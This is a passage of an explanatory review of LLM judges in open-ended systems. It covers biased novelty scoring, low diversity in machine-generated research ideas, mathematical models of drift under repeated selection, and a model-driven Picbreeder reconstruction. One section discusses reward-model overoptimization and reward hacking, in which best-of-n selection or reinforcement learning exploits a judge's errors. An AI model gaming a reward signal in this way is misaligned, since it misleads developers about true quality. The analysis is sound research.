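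Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, studied this mismatch with six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models mentioned 65% to 80% of the points reviewers made about what was already known, and 61% to 70% of their points about what was new. But the models gave mostly middling scores, and five of the six did not correctly identify any idea at either end of the scale.

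The models' scores were off by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average. Given the distribution of scores in the test set, a judge that gave every idea a 3 would be off by 0.86. The best macro-F1 was 17.1, while assigning scores entirely at random would produce about 18. The macro-F1 comparison is a little harsh on the models, because the metric heavily penalises a judge that never uses the ends of the scale. By average error, the models were still much better than random.

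Schopf and colleagues argue that the models' internal activations contain a more accurate judgment than their answers do. To extract it, they trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the end of its reasoning. Across nine open models, macro-F1 scores ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, on average about 22% higher than with the best alternative method for each model. The improvement supports their explanation, but the classifier also learned how reviewers use the scale from about 1,100 scored examples, and the scores are still low.

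The similarity between the models' reasons and the reviewers' may be less impressive than it appears. A language model combined the reviewers' comments into one explanation per idea, and another model decided which points matched. The model judges also raised many points that the reviewers had not, and a longer list is more likely to include the reviewers' points. The scores are also imperfect because they come from the reviews that Liu and Zhai found to mix novelty with quality.

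Clustered scores could harm an open-ended system as much as inaccurate ones. If nearly every idea gets a 3 or a 4, the judge can't identify the few worth developing, and small effects of wording can decide which ideas pass a threshold between those scores. A plausible written reason doesn't prevent this, because a developer who reads it may trust a score that doesn't follow from it.

### Questions that sound like gaps in the literature

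Scientists often justify a study by pointing to a gap in earlier research, and models have learned to write in this form. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested whether judges can distinguish a good research question from one that merely has the right form. The researchers reconstructed 1,434 questions that computer science papers had pursued, then gave six models the earlier work behind each question and asked for five new questions.

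For 50 of these items, two experts and two model judges decided whether the original question or GPT-5.5's best alternative was less obvious.

| Who judged | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the original question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts and the models had opposite preferences. Ordinary self-preference can't explain Gemini's choices, because Gemini had worded the original questions and still favoured GPT-5.5's questions. The original questions came from work that people had pursued and published, but they had no human style for the experts to recognise.

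However, these figures overstate the models' preference for generated questions, because the researchers compared one original question with the highest-scoring of five generated ones. A judge that scored all six at random, without ties, would rank a generated question first five times out of six, or 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore not good evidence that it favours generated questions in general. The disagreement with the experts is more informative, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only two experts and they agreed with each other on only 60% of the items.

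The experts said that many generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to one of the background papers. The judges may have missed this problem, since a question about a small variation on a single paper can be new but unproductive. Measuring text similarity did not detect it either, because the original questions were closer to the background papers than the generated ones were.

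Asking directly about narrowness worked better. Gemini rated how closely each question was tied to a single source, from 0 (broad) to 3 (narrow). The original questions averaged 0.47, while the six models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.55, even though they included only the broadest of each model's five questions. Gemini could evidently detect the fault the experts described, but it gave that fault too little weight when asked to judge novelty.

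## Counting the variety in machine-generated research ideas

Novelty scores given to one idea at a time can't reveal a lack of variety, because variety depends on how the ideas differ from one another. If a system proposes the same good idea a hundred times in different words, a judge that compares each proposal with the published literature could correctly call all hundred novel, and the average score would be excellent. OMNI-EPIC partly guards against this by comparing each new task with its neighbours in the archive. In the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), only 38% of 24 runnable systems reported even a basic novelty check.

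### Two measures and their blind spots

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the two usual measures of variety both compare these lists. The cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the texts have nearly the same meaning and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

- Share of non-duplicates = the share of ideas whose similarity to every earlier idea stays below a threshold, such as 0.8.
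- Mean pairwise distance = 1 − the average cosine similarity over all pairs of ideas.

Mean distance can hide repetition. If completely unrelated ideas are a distance of 1 apart, 50 copies of one idea and 50 copies of an unrelated one have a mean distance of about 0.5, the same as 100 different ideas that are all 0.5 apart.

The share of non-duplicates catches these copies, but it tends to fall as the set grows, because each new idea has more earlier ones it could match. False matches also add up. If just 1% of pairs of truly different ideas exceeded the threshold by accident, and these accidents were independent, an idea compared with 200 different earlier ones would have about an 87% chance of counting as a duplicate.

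Both measures also depend on how the embedding model represents wording. They may count an old method as a new idea if it has an invented name, and may count two different solutions to the same problem as one idea if the solutions share most of their vocabulary.

### Four thousand ideas and two hundred survivors

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from natural language processing researchers with ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea, and the system generated a matching idea on the same topic for each. A model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 experts, some of whom had also written ideas, reviewed them without knowing their source. On a ten-point scale, the machine ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

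The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people. Most of them came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was fairly ordinary for them, whereas the machine ideas were the highest-ranked of a very large number of candidates.

Si and colleagues' system generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic. The prompt included the titles of all the earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them, but only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, passed a duplicate check with a threshold of 0.8. The count levelled off well before the end. The researchers chose the threshold by inspecting pairs of ideas, which could easily miss a false-match rate of 1%, so the true number of distinct ideas may be higher. They also had no set of 4,000 human ideas for comparison. Still, the system earned higher novelty scores than the experts, even though most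 of the ideas it generated were flagged as duplicates.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A narrower set of ideas might be acceptable if machine ideas were much better individually. To test how well the ratings held up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the machine ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers received ideas at random within their preferred topics, spent an average of 103 hours on them, and wrote short papers. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a person or a machine.

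| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The machine ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, but none of these differences is significant when each idea counts once. The experiment therefore shows that the machine ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

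The fall in novelty is odd, because the researchers were not allowed to change the proposed method. Perhaps a full paper makes it easier to recognise a method that resembles earlier work. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about machine ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Excitement is the rating closest to interestingness, so a judge that keeps the most exciting proposals may not keep the ones that turn out well.

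### Sameness within and across models

Using several models may add little variety to the ideas they generate. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average, and two Qwen models gave the same motto word for word.

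These figures look less dramatic with a better baseline. For scale, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, though less than the first comparison suggested.

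The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if the models' answers were completely separate, and from about 22 models on average if they were completely mixed.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to, which avoids embeddings. Of the original study's answers that they could obtain, 90% compared time to a river. People have made this comparison since antiquity, so the models may be amplifying a human habit or just preserving it. Only human answers to the same request could settle this, and neither study has them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

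### Product ideas from before ChatGPT

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, avoided this problem by using ideas that business students had written in 2021. The students had to invent a product for college students that would sell for $50 or less. The researchers compared 200 of these ideas with 200 from GPT-4. GPT-4 generated half of its ideas from the same instructions the students received, and the other half from those instructions plus six successful examples.

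The average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 to 0.43 for GPT-4. When a model rephrased all the ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so writing style explains little of it. The researchers then analysed data from three earlier studies. The machine ideas were less varied in all three, but the size of the gap differed greatly. GPT-3's alternative uses for an object were only slightly more alike than people's (0.19 against 0.17). For problems that a business could solve by reusing or recycling materials, the figures were 0.45 to 0.64 with GPT-4 and 0.25 for people.

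Potential customers gave the GPT-4 ideas an average purchase probability of 46% to 49%, compared with 40% for the students' ideas. GPT-4 also produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, so a company that kept only those 40 would draw mostly on the less varied group. Among the students' ideas, those furthest from any GPT-4 idea also had lower purchase ratings. Selecting ideas one by one can therefore reduce variety even when the judges are people rather than a biased model.

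### A habit of combining things

Embedding distance measures how similar ideas are but doesn't show what they have in common. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for recurring types of idea. They took 11,683 papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, identified four to eight earlier works behind each, and gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models. Each model proposed a new idea, to be compared with the human idea in the published paper. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted every idea into one of seven types of motivation and one of seven types of method.

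| Share of ideas | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1%–64.2% |
| Main method is to synthesise or unify | 5.1% | 22.5%–38.7% |

Chen and colleagues measured variety with normalised entropy, which is 1 if ideas are spread evenly over the seven types and 0 if they all belong to one. The entropy for motivations was 0.93 for people and 0.55 to 0.76 for the models. "Integrate" was the main verb in the one-sentence summaries of 34% of the ideas from two of the models and 2% of the ideas from people. People more often replaced a component or separated two mechanisms that earlier work had treated as one.

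The task is to find research gaps across several papers, so it may invite ideas that connect them. But alternative prompts gave similar results, as did using summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts. The models proposed such ideas more often when allowed to reason at length. The share of Qwen3-8B's ideas motivated by connecting lines of work rose from 50% to 71%. The human ideas also had an advantage because they all came from finished, published papers, while the models' ideas were first attempts.

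Different models also tended to produce similar ideas. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were given the same earlier works, their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83, while the human idea's similarity to theirs was 0.72 and 0.78. Some of the similarity between models could come from a shared writing style, but it is another reason to doubt that a second model will supply the ideas the first one misses.

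### How a judge and generator can hide the narrowing

A judge with the same preference for combinations would not detect that the generator overproduces them. Sternlicht and colleagues found signs of this preference in their judges when the prompt did not warn against it.

Suppose 55% of a generator's ideas connect separate lines of work, and the judge accepts 60% of these and 40% of the rest. It accepts 51% of all ideas, which seems reasonably selective, but the share that connect separate lines of work rises from 55% to 65%. Each of these ideas may come with a sound argument for its novelty. A duplicate check wouldn't help much, because a plan to unify two theories of protein folding and a plan to merge two ways of training robots are about different subjects and would probably have very different embeddings.

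The generator can also hide the judge's bias. If it rarely proposes anything except combinations, the judge can rarely reject other kinds of idea, so the judge's records will contain little evidence of the bias. A high acceptance rate could therefore mean that the generator is good or that the two models share a bias. Developers could tell these apart by giving the judge ideas from another source, ideally people.

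*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that scores for single ideas can fail to reflect changes in variety. Changing how a system selected background papers changed the variety of its ideas by up to 18%, but average quality and novelty changed much less.

A judge can also remove good alternatives by ranking equally good answers instead of treating them as ties. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that model judges agreed less with people on answers that people had rated about equally. Some of that drop is automatic, since removing the clearest differences in quality lowers almost any correlation. But the judge's own preferences can still decide these close cases.

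These studies did not combine a judge and a generator with known shared habits in one system and measure how much variety remained. The concealment is therefore an inference from separate findings about what models write and what they reward.

### What widens the set, and by how much

The simplest way to get more varied ideas is to ask for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to avoid what most language models would write. All five made the answers more varied by most of the embedding measures. But the effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 with the best rewordings, and that could be chance. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers did fall, from 48% to about 35%. Much of the gain on the embedding measures may have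 come from more varied wording.

Giving a model background papers can reduce or increase the variety of its ideas, depending partly on whether the papers change. Wang and colleagues generated 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics, with either no papers or eight papers chosen by one of five methods. In their main comparison, ideas generated from the same eight papers were 6% to 18% less varied than ideas generated without any. When the researchers pooled ideas from ten different sets of papers, four of the five methods gave 10% to 18% more variety than using no papers. A system that uses retrieval should therefore change the papers often. On average, retrieval slightly increased variety in the 2025 models and slightly reduced it in their 2026 successors, mainly because the successors produced more varied ideas without any papers. The study had no human ideas, so it can't show how much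 of the gap between models and people retrieval closes.

Terwiesch and colleagues did have a human benchmark. The students' ideas had a mean pairwise distance of 0.773, compared with 0.585 for the original GPT-4 without examples. A pool of ideas from four companies' models reached 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score. Most of the improvement came from better models, since GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.756 by itself. The pool scored only about 0.03 higher than its four members did on average, which fits the evidence that different models produce similar ideas. OpenAI's o3-mini scored just 0.495 despite being newer, largely because it kept proposing desk organisers.

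Generating each idea in a fresh session sharply reduced variety, probably because the model couldn't see what it had already proposed. Random personas and design constraints increased it, and having people choose the problem for the model to solve worked particularly well. Coverage also kept growing as the number of ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, and it almost matched the students' coverage, though some areas the students had explored remained hard to reach. This is more encouraging than the plateau in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, but the two studies used different tasks, models and measures.

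In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) had several agents with different academic backgrounds search the literature and revise ideas together. They report that the resulting ideas were more varied than those of competing systems, but that comparison doesn't show how close the ideas came to human variety.

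The largest comparison with human research is *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 90,000 proposals by six models in four areas of computer science. The models could search papers published up to 2025, and the researchers compared the resulting proposals with papers people published in 2026. To measure variety, they had a language model summarise each proposal in five parts, including its problem, approach and research plan. Another model checked which parts matched those of similar proposals from the same group. The score is the share of parts without a match, with extra weight for parts that rarely match.

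In research on automating science, people scored 87.5%. The table compares models that chose their own direction with models that were given a topic and could read proposals from an earlier round. The last column is calculated from the scores.

| Model | Own direction | Assigned topic and earlier proposals | Share of gap with people closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12.9% | 63.3% | 68% |
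| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0% | 63.8% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.2% | 73.6% | 78% |
| K2 Horizon | 38.4% | 78.0% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.6% | 67.2% | 59% |

Assigned topics account for much of the gain, since K2 Horizon reached 80.3% with a topic alone. In machine-learning systems, another of the four areas, it scored within half a point of people when it could also read earlier proposals. These comparisons with people probably favor the models, because items in a larger group have more chances to match another item. Each model group had only 300 proposals, while the human groups had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers. Some of the variety also came from the existing literature, which the researchers used to choose the topics. Telling the models which topics were already crowded, without assigning one, helped much less.

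Greater variety did not bring the models' ideas much closer to the ones people pursued. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the content of human papers also appeared in the models' proposals. On average, this overlap was only 18% as high as the overlap between human papers. Assigning topics made little difference, and the gains from generating up to 17 times as many proposals soon levelled off. The models often identified the same problems as people but rarely proposed the same approaches.

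A proposal that matches no human paper could still be an opportunity that people missed. To test this, eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below the papers they matched. Proposals without a match scored 26 points below human papers that no model had matched. However, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received the lowest ratings, possibly because vague proposals match more easily, so matching is not a reliable sign of quality. The reviewers also saw only the documents, and the execution study showed how much such ratings can change once someone carries out the research.

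## Theory: how a small bias grows under repeated selection

A judge that accepts one kind of item 5% more often than another would look almost unbiased in a single round of tests. The effect of this bias after a hundred rounds depends largely on what the system does with its older items. The two cases below use invented numbers and do not model any real system. In both, some items have a showy trait, such as bright colours, that adds nothing to their value. Offspring always inherit the trait, and the judge accepts about 88% of showy items and 84% of plain ones.

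### When each generation replaces the last

Let p be the share of showy items. If all items have equally many offspring, the accepted offspring are showy and plain in the ratio 1.05p to 1 − p. The odds of the trait in the next generation are therefore

p′ / (1 − p′) = 1.05 × p / (1 − p).

After t rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.05ᵗ. A starting share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Fifty rounds multiply these odds by 11.5, raising the share to 56%, and a hundred rounds multiply them by 131, raising it to 94%. The share rises by less than half a percentage point in the first round, so a short trial probably wouldn't show the drift. The overall acceptance rate stays between 84% and 88%, so it wouldn't show the drift either.

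Researchers have studied this case mainly in generative models that learn from their own selected output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when a model retrains only on samples people selected, the average preference score reaches its maximum and the variation in scores vanishes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that an image generator retrained this way produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest preference score.

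*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also lets people's preferences drift towards whatever the model shows them. It finds that the system can then settle on any single item that has a large enough head start. The same could happen to a model judge if its developers kept retraining it on ratings from people who had grown used to its selections.

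### When the archive only grows

Now suppose that the system never removes anything and draws each parent at random from the whole archive. Let S and P be the numbers of showy and plain items. New showy items arrive at a rate proportional to 1.05S and new plain items at a rate proportional to P, so on average

dS/dP = 1.05 × S/P.

The solution is S = cP^1.05, where c is a constant, so the odds S/P grow as P^0.05. While most items are plain, the odds grow roughly as the size of the archive to the power 0.05. If the archive grows a thousandfold, the odds increase by a factor of only about 1.4, which raises a 10% share to about 14%. For the share to reach 56%, the archive would have to grow more than 10²¹-fold.

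The drift is slow because the old items remain and can still become parents. The judge's preference changes the whole population every round in the replacement case, whereas in the growing archive it affects only the new items, which make up a shrinking fraction of the total. Each doubling of the archive raises the odds by about 3.5%, however many rounds the doubling takes.

Mathematicians model such processes with Pólya urns, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with more balls. *Strong laws for balanced triangular urns* (2008) proves for one class of urns that the number of balls of each colour grows as a power of the number of draws, sometimes with a logarithmic factor. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) extends results of this kind to urns where the additions are random and differ between colours, as when a judge sometimes rejects an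 item. The constant c that multiplies the power varies randomly from run to run, and luck in the early draws affects it most.

This luck can easily hide a bias. With a neutral judge and an archive that starts with one showy item and nine plain ones, 90% of runs would end with showy items making up between about 0.6% and 28% of the archive, so a single run could not reveal an average shift of four percentage points.

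Drift speeds up again if the judge's scores also determine which items become parents. Suppose showy items score 5% higher and an item's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. The judge's preference then applies twice, once to parents and once to offspring, which roughly doubles the exponent to 0.10.

Choosing parents more strictly has a much larger effect. If scores follow a bell curve and the showy trait adds a fifth of a standard deviation, a lenient threshold produces the acceptance rates of 88% and 84% assumed above. But a showy item is about 1.4 times as likely as a plain one to score in the top tenth, so if only the top tenth become parents, the exponent rises to nearly 0.5.

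| How the system works | Length of run | Showy share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation replaces the last | 50 rounds | 56% |
| Each generation replaces the last | 100 rounds | 94% |
| Keeps everything, random parents | Archive grows 1,000-fold | 14% |
| Keeps everything, parents in proportion to score | Archive grows 1,000-fold | 18% |
| Keeps everything, parents from the top tenth | Archive grows 1,000-fold | about 65% |

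The AI Scientist's more open-ended mode resembles the last row because it builds on the experiment the model ranks highest. Keeping every old item slows drift only if the old items continue to have offspring.

### Separating selection from inheritance

Both cases assume that offspring copy the trait perfectly. To relax this assumption, it helps to use an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe biological evolution:

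change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is the amount of the trait in an item, w is the item's number of offspring relative to the average, and Δz is the offspring's trait value minus the parent's. The first term, a covariance, measures selection and is positive when items with more of the trait have more offspring. The second term measures transmission, which is any systematic change in the trait between parent and offspring.

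Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models that learn from rewards. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. When they were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on its final answers. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change.

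A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to accompany something that is. For example, if the generator tends to write colourful descriptions for tasks that the judge likes for other reasons, bright colours can fill an archive without the judge liking them. Soubki and colleagues point out that the equation accounts for past changes but does not forecast later ones, because the covariance can change during training.

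The transmission term can also cause drift by itself. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five earlier ones. In one simulation, learners preferred teachers with simple, predictable songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but simplified the songs slightly when recalling them. In a third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The graphs of average complexity looked almost identical in all three simulations.

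An archive full of showy items is weak evidence that the judge favours them, because the generator could also be the cause. Suppose the judge is neutral and each generation replaces the last, but the generator makes 2% of the offspring of plain items showy. The share of showy items would rise from 10% to 67% after 50 rounds, more than with the biased judge. To identify the cause, developers would have to record each item's parents and compare how common showy items are before and after the judge's decision.

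Imperfect copying can also stop drift. If 5% of the offspring of showy items lose the trait and plain items never gain it, the advantage the judge gives showy items is too small to maintain the trait, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1. If only 2% lose it, the trait spreads until it reaches about 58% of the population.

An experiment with music suggests that this limit matters in practice. In *Evolution of music by public choice*, MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012) bred short audio loops for 2,513 generations, using ratings from 6,931 people to select the parents. The loops quickly became more musical, then progress slowed. Using the Price equation, they attributed the slowdown mostly to less faithful inheritance. According to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*, this is likely because mixing two parents can separate features that work well together,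 and mutations can easily damage the structures that make music pleasing.

Imperfect inheritance may hold back good qualities more than showy ones. A language model can easily copy bright colours or a confident tone into a new item, but is more likely to lose a clever idea that depends on several parts working together.

### When common traits lose their appeal

The calculations so far assume that the showy trait has the same advantage whether it is rare or common. But a judge that compares each new item with the archive may stop favouring bright colours once they are everywhere. *Conformity bias in the cultural transmission of music sampling traditions* calls such preferences frequency-based. Under a novelty bias, people disproportionately adopt rare variants, and under a conformity bias, common ones. The paper cites evidence of a novelty bias for dissonant intervals in Western classical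 music and a conformity bias for rhythms in Japanese enka songs.

A novelty bias can stop drift completely. If the showy trait's 5% advantage shrinks by two percentage points for every ten-point rise in its share, the advantage reaches zero at a share of 25%. Above that level the judge favours plain items, so the share tends to return to 25%.

This works only if the judge notices that the trait is common, which is hard with a habit like connecting separate lines of work, because the subjects keep changing. A conformity bias would make the problem worse, because it would give traits a larger advantage as they spread. Some model judges may have this bias, since those in the story ratings discussed earlier gave lower scores to stories that differed more from the rest.

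New items from outside the loop also limit drift. If 10% of each generation comes from a source where 10% of items are showy, the showy share in the replacement example settles at 16% instead of approaching 100%. Wei and colleagues prove more generally that when each round of retraining includes enough reference data, the system reaches the same stable mixture from any starting point. Less reference data may not guarantee this.

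Random errors by the judge don't push the trait in either direction, and they weaken any bias the judge has. If half of the judge's verdicts were coin flips, the showy items' advantage would fall from 5% to about 3%. But the errors cancel only on average. With 100 items and complete replacement each round, a standard approximation from population genetics gives the showy trait a 62% chance of taking over and a 38% chance of disappearing. With 1,000 items, it almost never disappears.

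### Choosing the highest score

When a system keeps only the item with the highest score, random errors do not cancel. The winner is likely to be good, but the judge is also likely to have overrated it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. If an item's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both follow bell curves, and the average error is zero, then

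expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If quality and error vary equally, half of the top-scoring item's apparent lead over the average is error. The top-scoring item of 1,000 would seem to be 4.6 standard deviations of quality above average but would really be about 2.3 above. A perfect judge would pick an item 3.2 above.

In this simple case, choosing from more candidates still improves the expected result. But if the judge's errors are occasionally enormous, the winner's score may be almost entirely error. Stricter selection also magnifies the effect of a consistent bias. The showy trait that made items 1.4 times as likely to be in the top tenth makes them about 1.7 times as likely to be in the top hundredth and 1.9 times as likely to be in the top thousandth.

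Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a system optimises against a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller ones on its preferences. They then generated n answers to each prompt and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, a method called best-of-n. For this method, the score from the stand-in followed

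R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the system would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The stand-in's score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the smaller model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000.

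Because d grows slowly with n, the score can decline very slowly as candidates are added. If it peaked at about 150 candidates, for example, it would return to its starting level only at about 24 million. Under reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself, the score followed a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β ln d). Reinforcement learning can also move the generator much further from its starting point, because each update builds on the last.

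The winner's curse alone can't explain the decline, because in the simple case a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that selection pushes answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

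These experiments used GPT-3 models, and later work has confirmed and refined the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not prevent the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n selection has this problem when n is large. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline but brings smaller gains each time.

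Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on d². With up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best scores across several reward models, including some trained on noisy preferences. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises the gain by only about 40%. And since d² is close to ln n for large n, the formula implies that developers should increase the number of candidates roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Choosing from more candidates than that mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

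*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that an overly conservative correction can reject better answers because they differ slightly from the training data. This would be especially harmful in open-ended search, where the system is supposed to find unfamiliar things.

### Which assumptions OMNI-EPIC meets

OMNI-EPIC resembles the growing archive much more than the replacement case, because it never deletes a task and, once a task is in the archive, the judge's verdict doesn't affect its chance of selection. It also accepts or rejects tasks one at a time instead of choosing the best of many, so Gao and colleagues' results don't apply directly. If the showy trait started at 10% and had a 5% advantage, growth from 3 tasks to about 200 would raise its share to only about 12%. Runs of that length are therefore too short to reveal a bias of this size.

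The judge's leniency also limits its influence. In the run where it rejected 1 task out of 23, even accepting every showy task would have given those tasks an advantage of only about 5%, assuming they were rare. A stricter judge could give them a much larger advantage.

The assumption of random parents holds only partly, because the generator reads up to five learned and five failed tasks related to the one drawn at random. Failed tasks are less common, so the generator reads each one more often. By the end of a run with 16 learned tasks and 6 failed ones, it would read five of the six failures every time. If showy tasks are harder to learn, they could have an outsized influence on new tasks, although the generator might also learn to avoid them.

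It is unknown how reliably a showy trait carries over from one task to later ones, but at least one example suggests that it can. Faldor and colleagues started the archive with a task about crossing a brightly striped bridge, and a later task combined a rainbow bridge with moving segments. Choosing the example tasks at random instead of by similarity would probably weaken this inheritance, but it might also slow learning. The robot learned 5 tasks in a single run with random examples and 16 in the main run.

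The comparison with ten similar tasks could create a novelty bias against common traits. This would happen if the judge treats a repeated style as a lack of novelty, but not if it considers only what the robot has to do.

The largest unknown is the generator. Because it is prompted for interesting tasks, any bias it has toward showy ones affects every proposal before the judge sees it. In Price's equation this effect would count as transmission, and a growing archive slows it less than it slows the effect of the judge's preference. If the generator made 2% of the offspring of plain tasks showy and the judge were neutral, a thousandfold increase in the archive would raise the share of showy tasks from 10% to about 22%, compared with 14% for the biased judge.

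## Runs in which models do the selecting, generation after generation

Few long runs have a model do the selecting, and few of those record enough data to check the drift calculations above. The closest to a direct test is a 2026 reconstruction of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures.

### Picbreeder and its visitors

Picbreeder ran from 2008 until around 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures, picked one or more they liked, and received 15 new ones descended from them. Visitors could repeat this as long as they wanted and then publish a picture, which others could "branch", or use as their own starting point. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that computed the brightness and colour of each point from its position. The program mutated these networks at random, so the only preferences involved were the visitors'.

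The site became a standard example of open-ended search because its visitors found recognisable pictures without a shared goal. They reached a butterfly in 90 generations and a skull in 74. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, researchers later made the skull the target of an automated search, and 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it. The skull's early ancestors presumably looked nothing like a skull. Visitors kept them because they looked promising for other reasons, but a program that rewarded resemblance to a skull would have discarded them.

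### A model takes the visitor's place

In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the start of a session, the model sees up to 100 published pictures, including the top-rated, the most branched and the newest. It branches one of them or starts from random pictures, breeds for 20 generations, and publishes one result with a title. After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rates a sample of the published pictures from 1 to 5, and these ratings help determine which pictures later sessions display.

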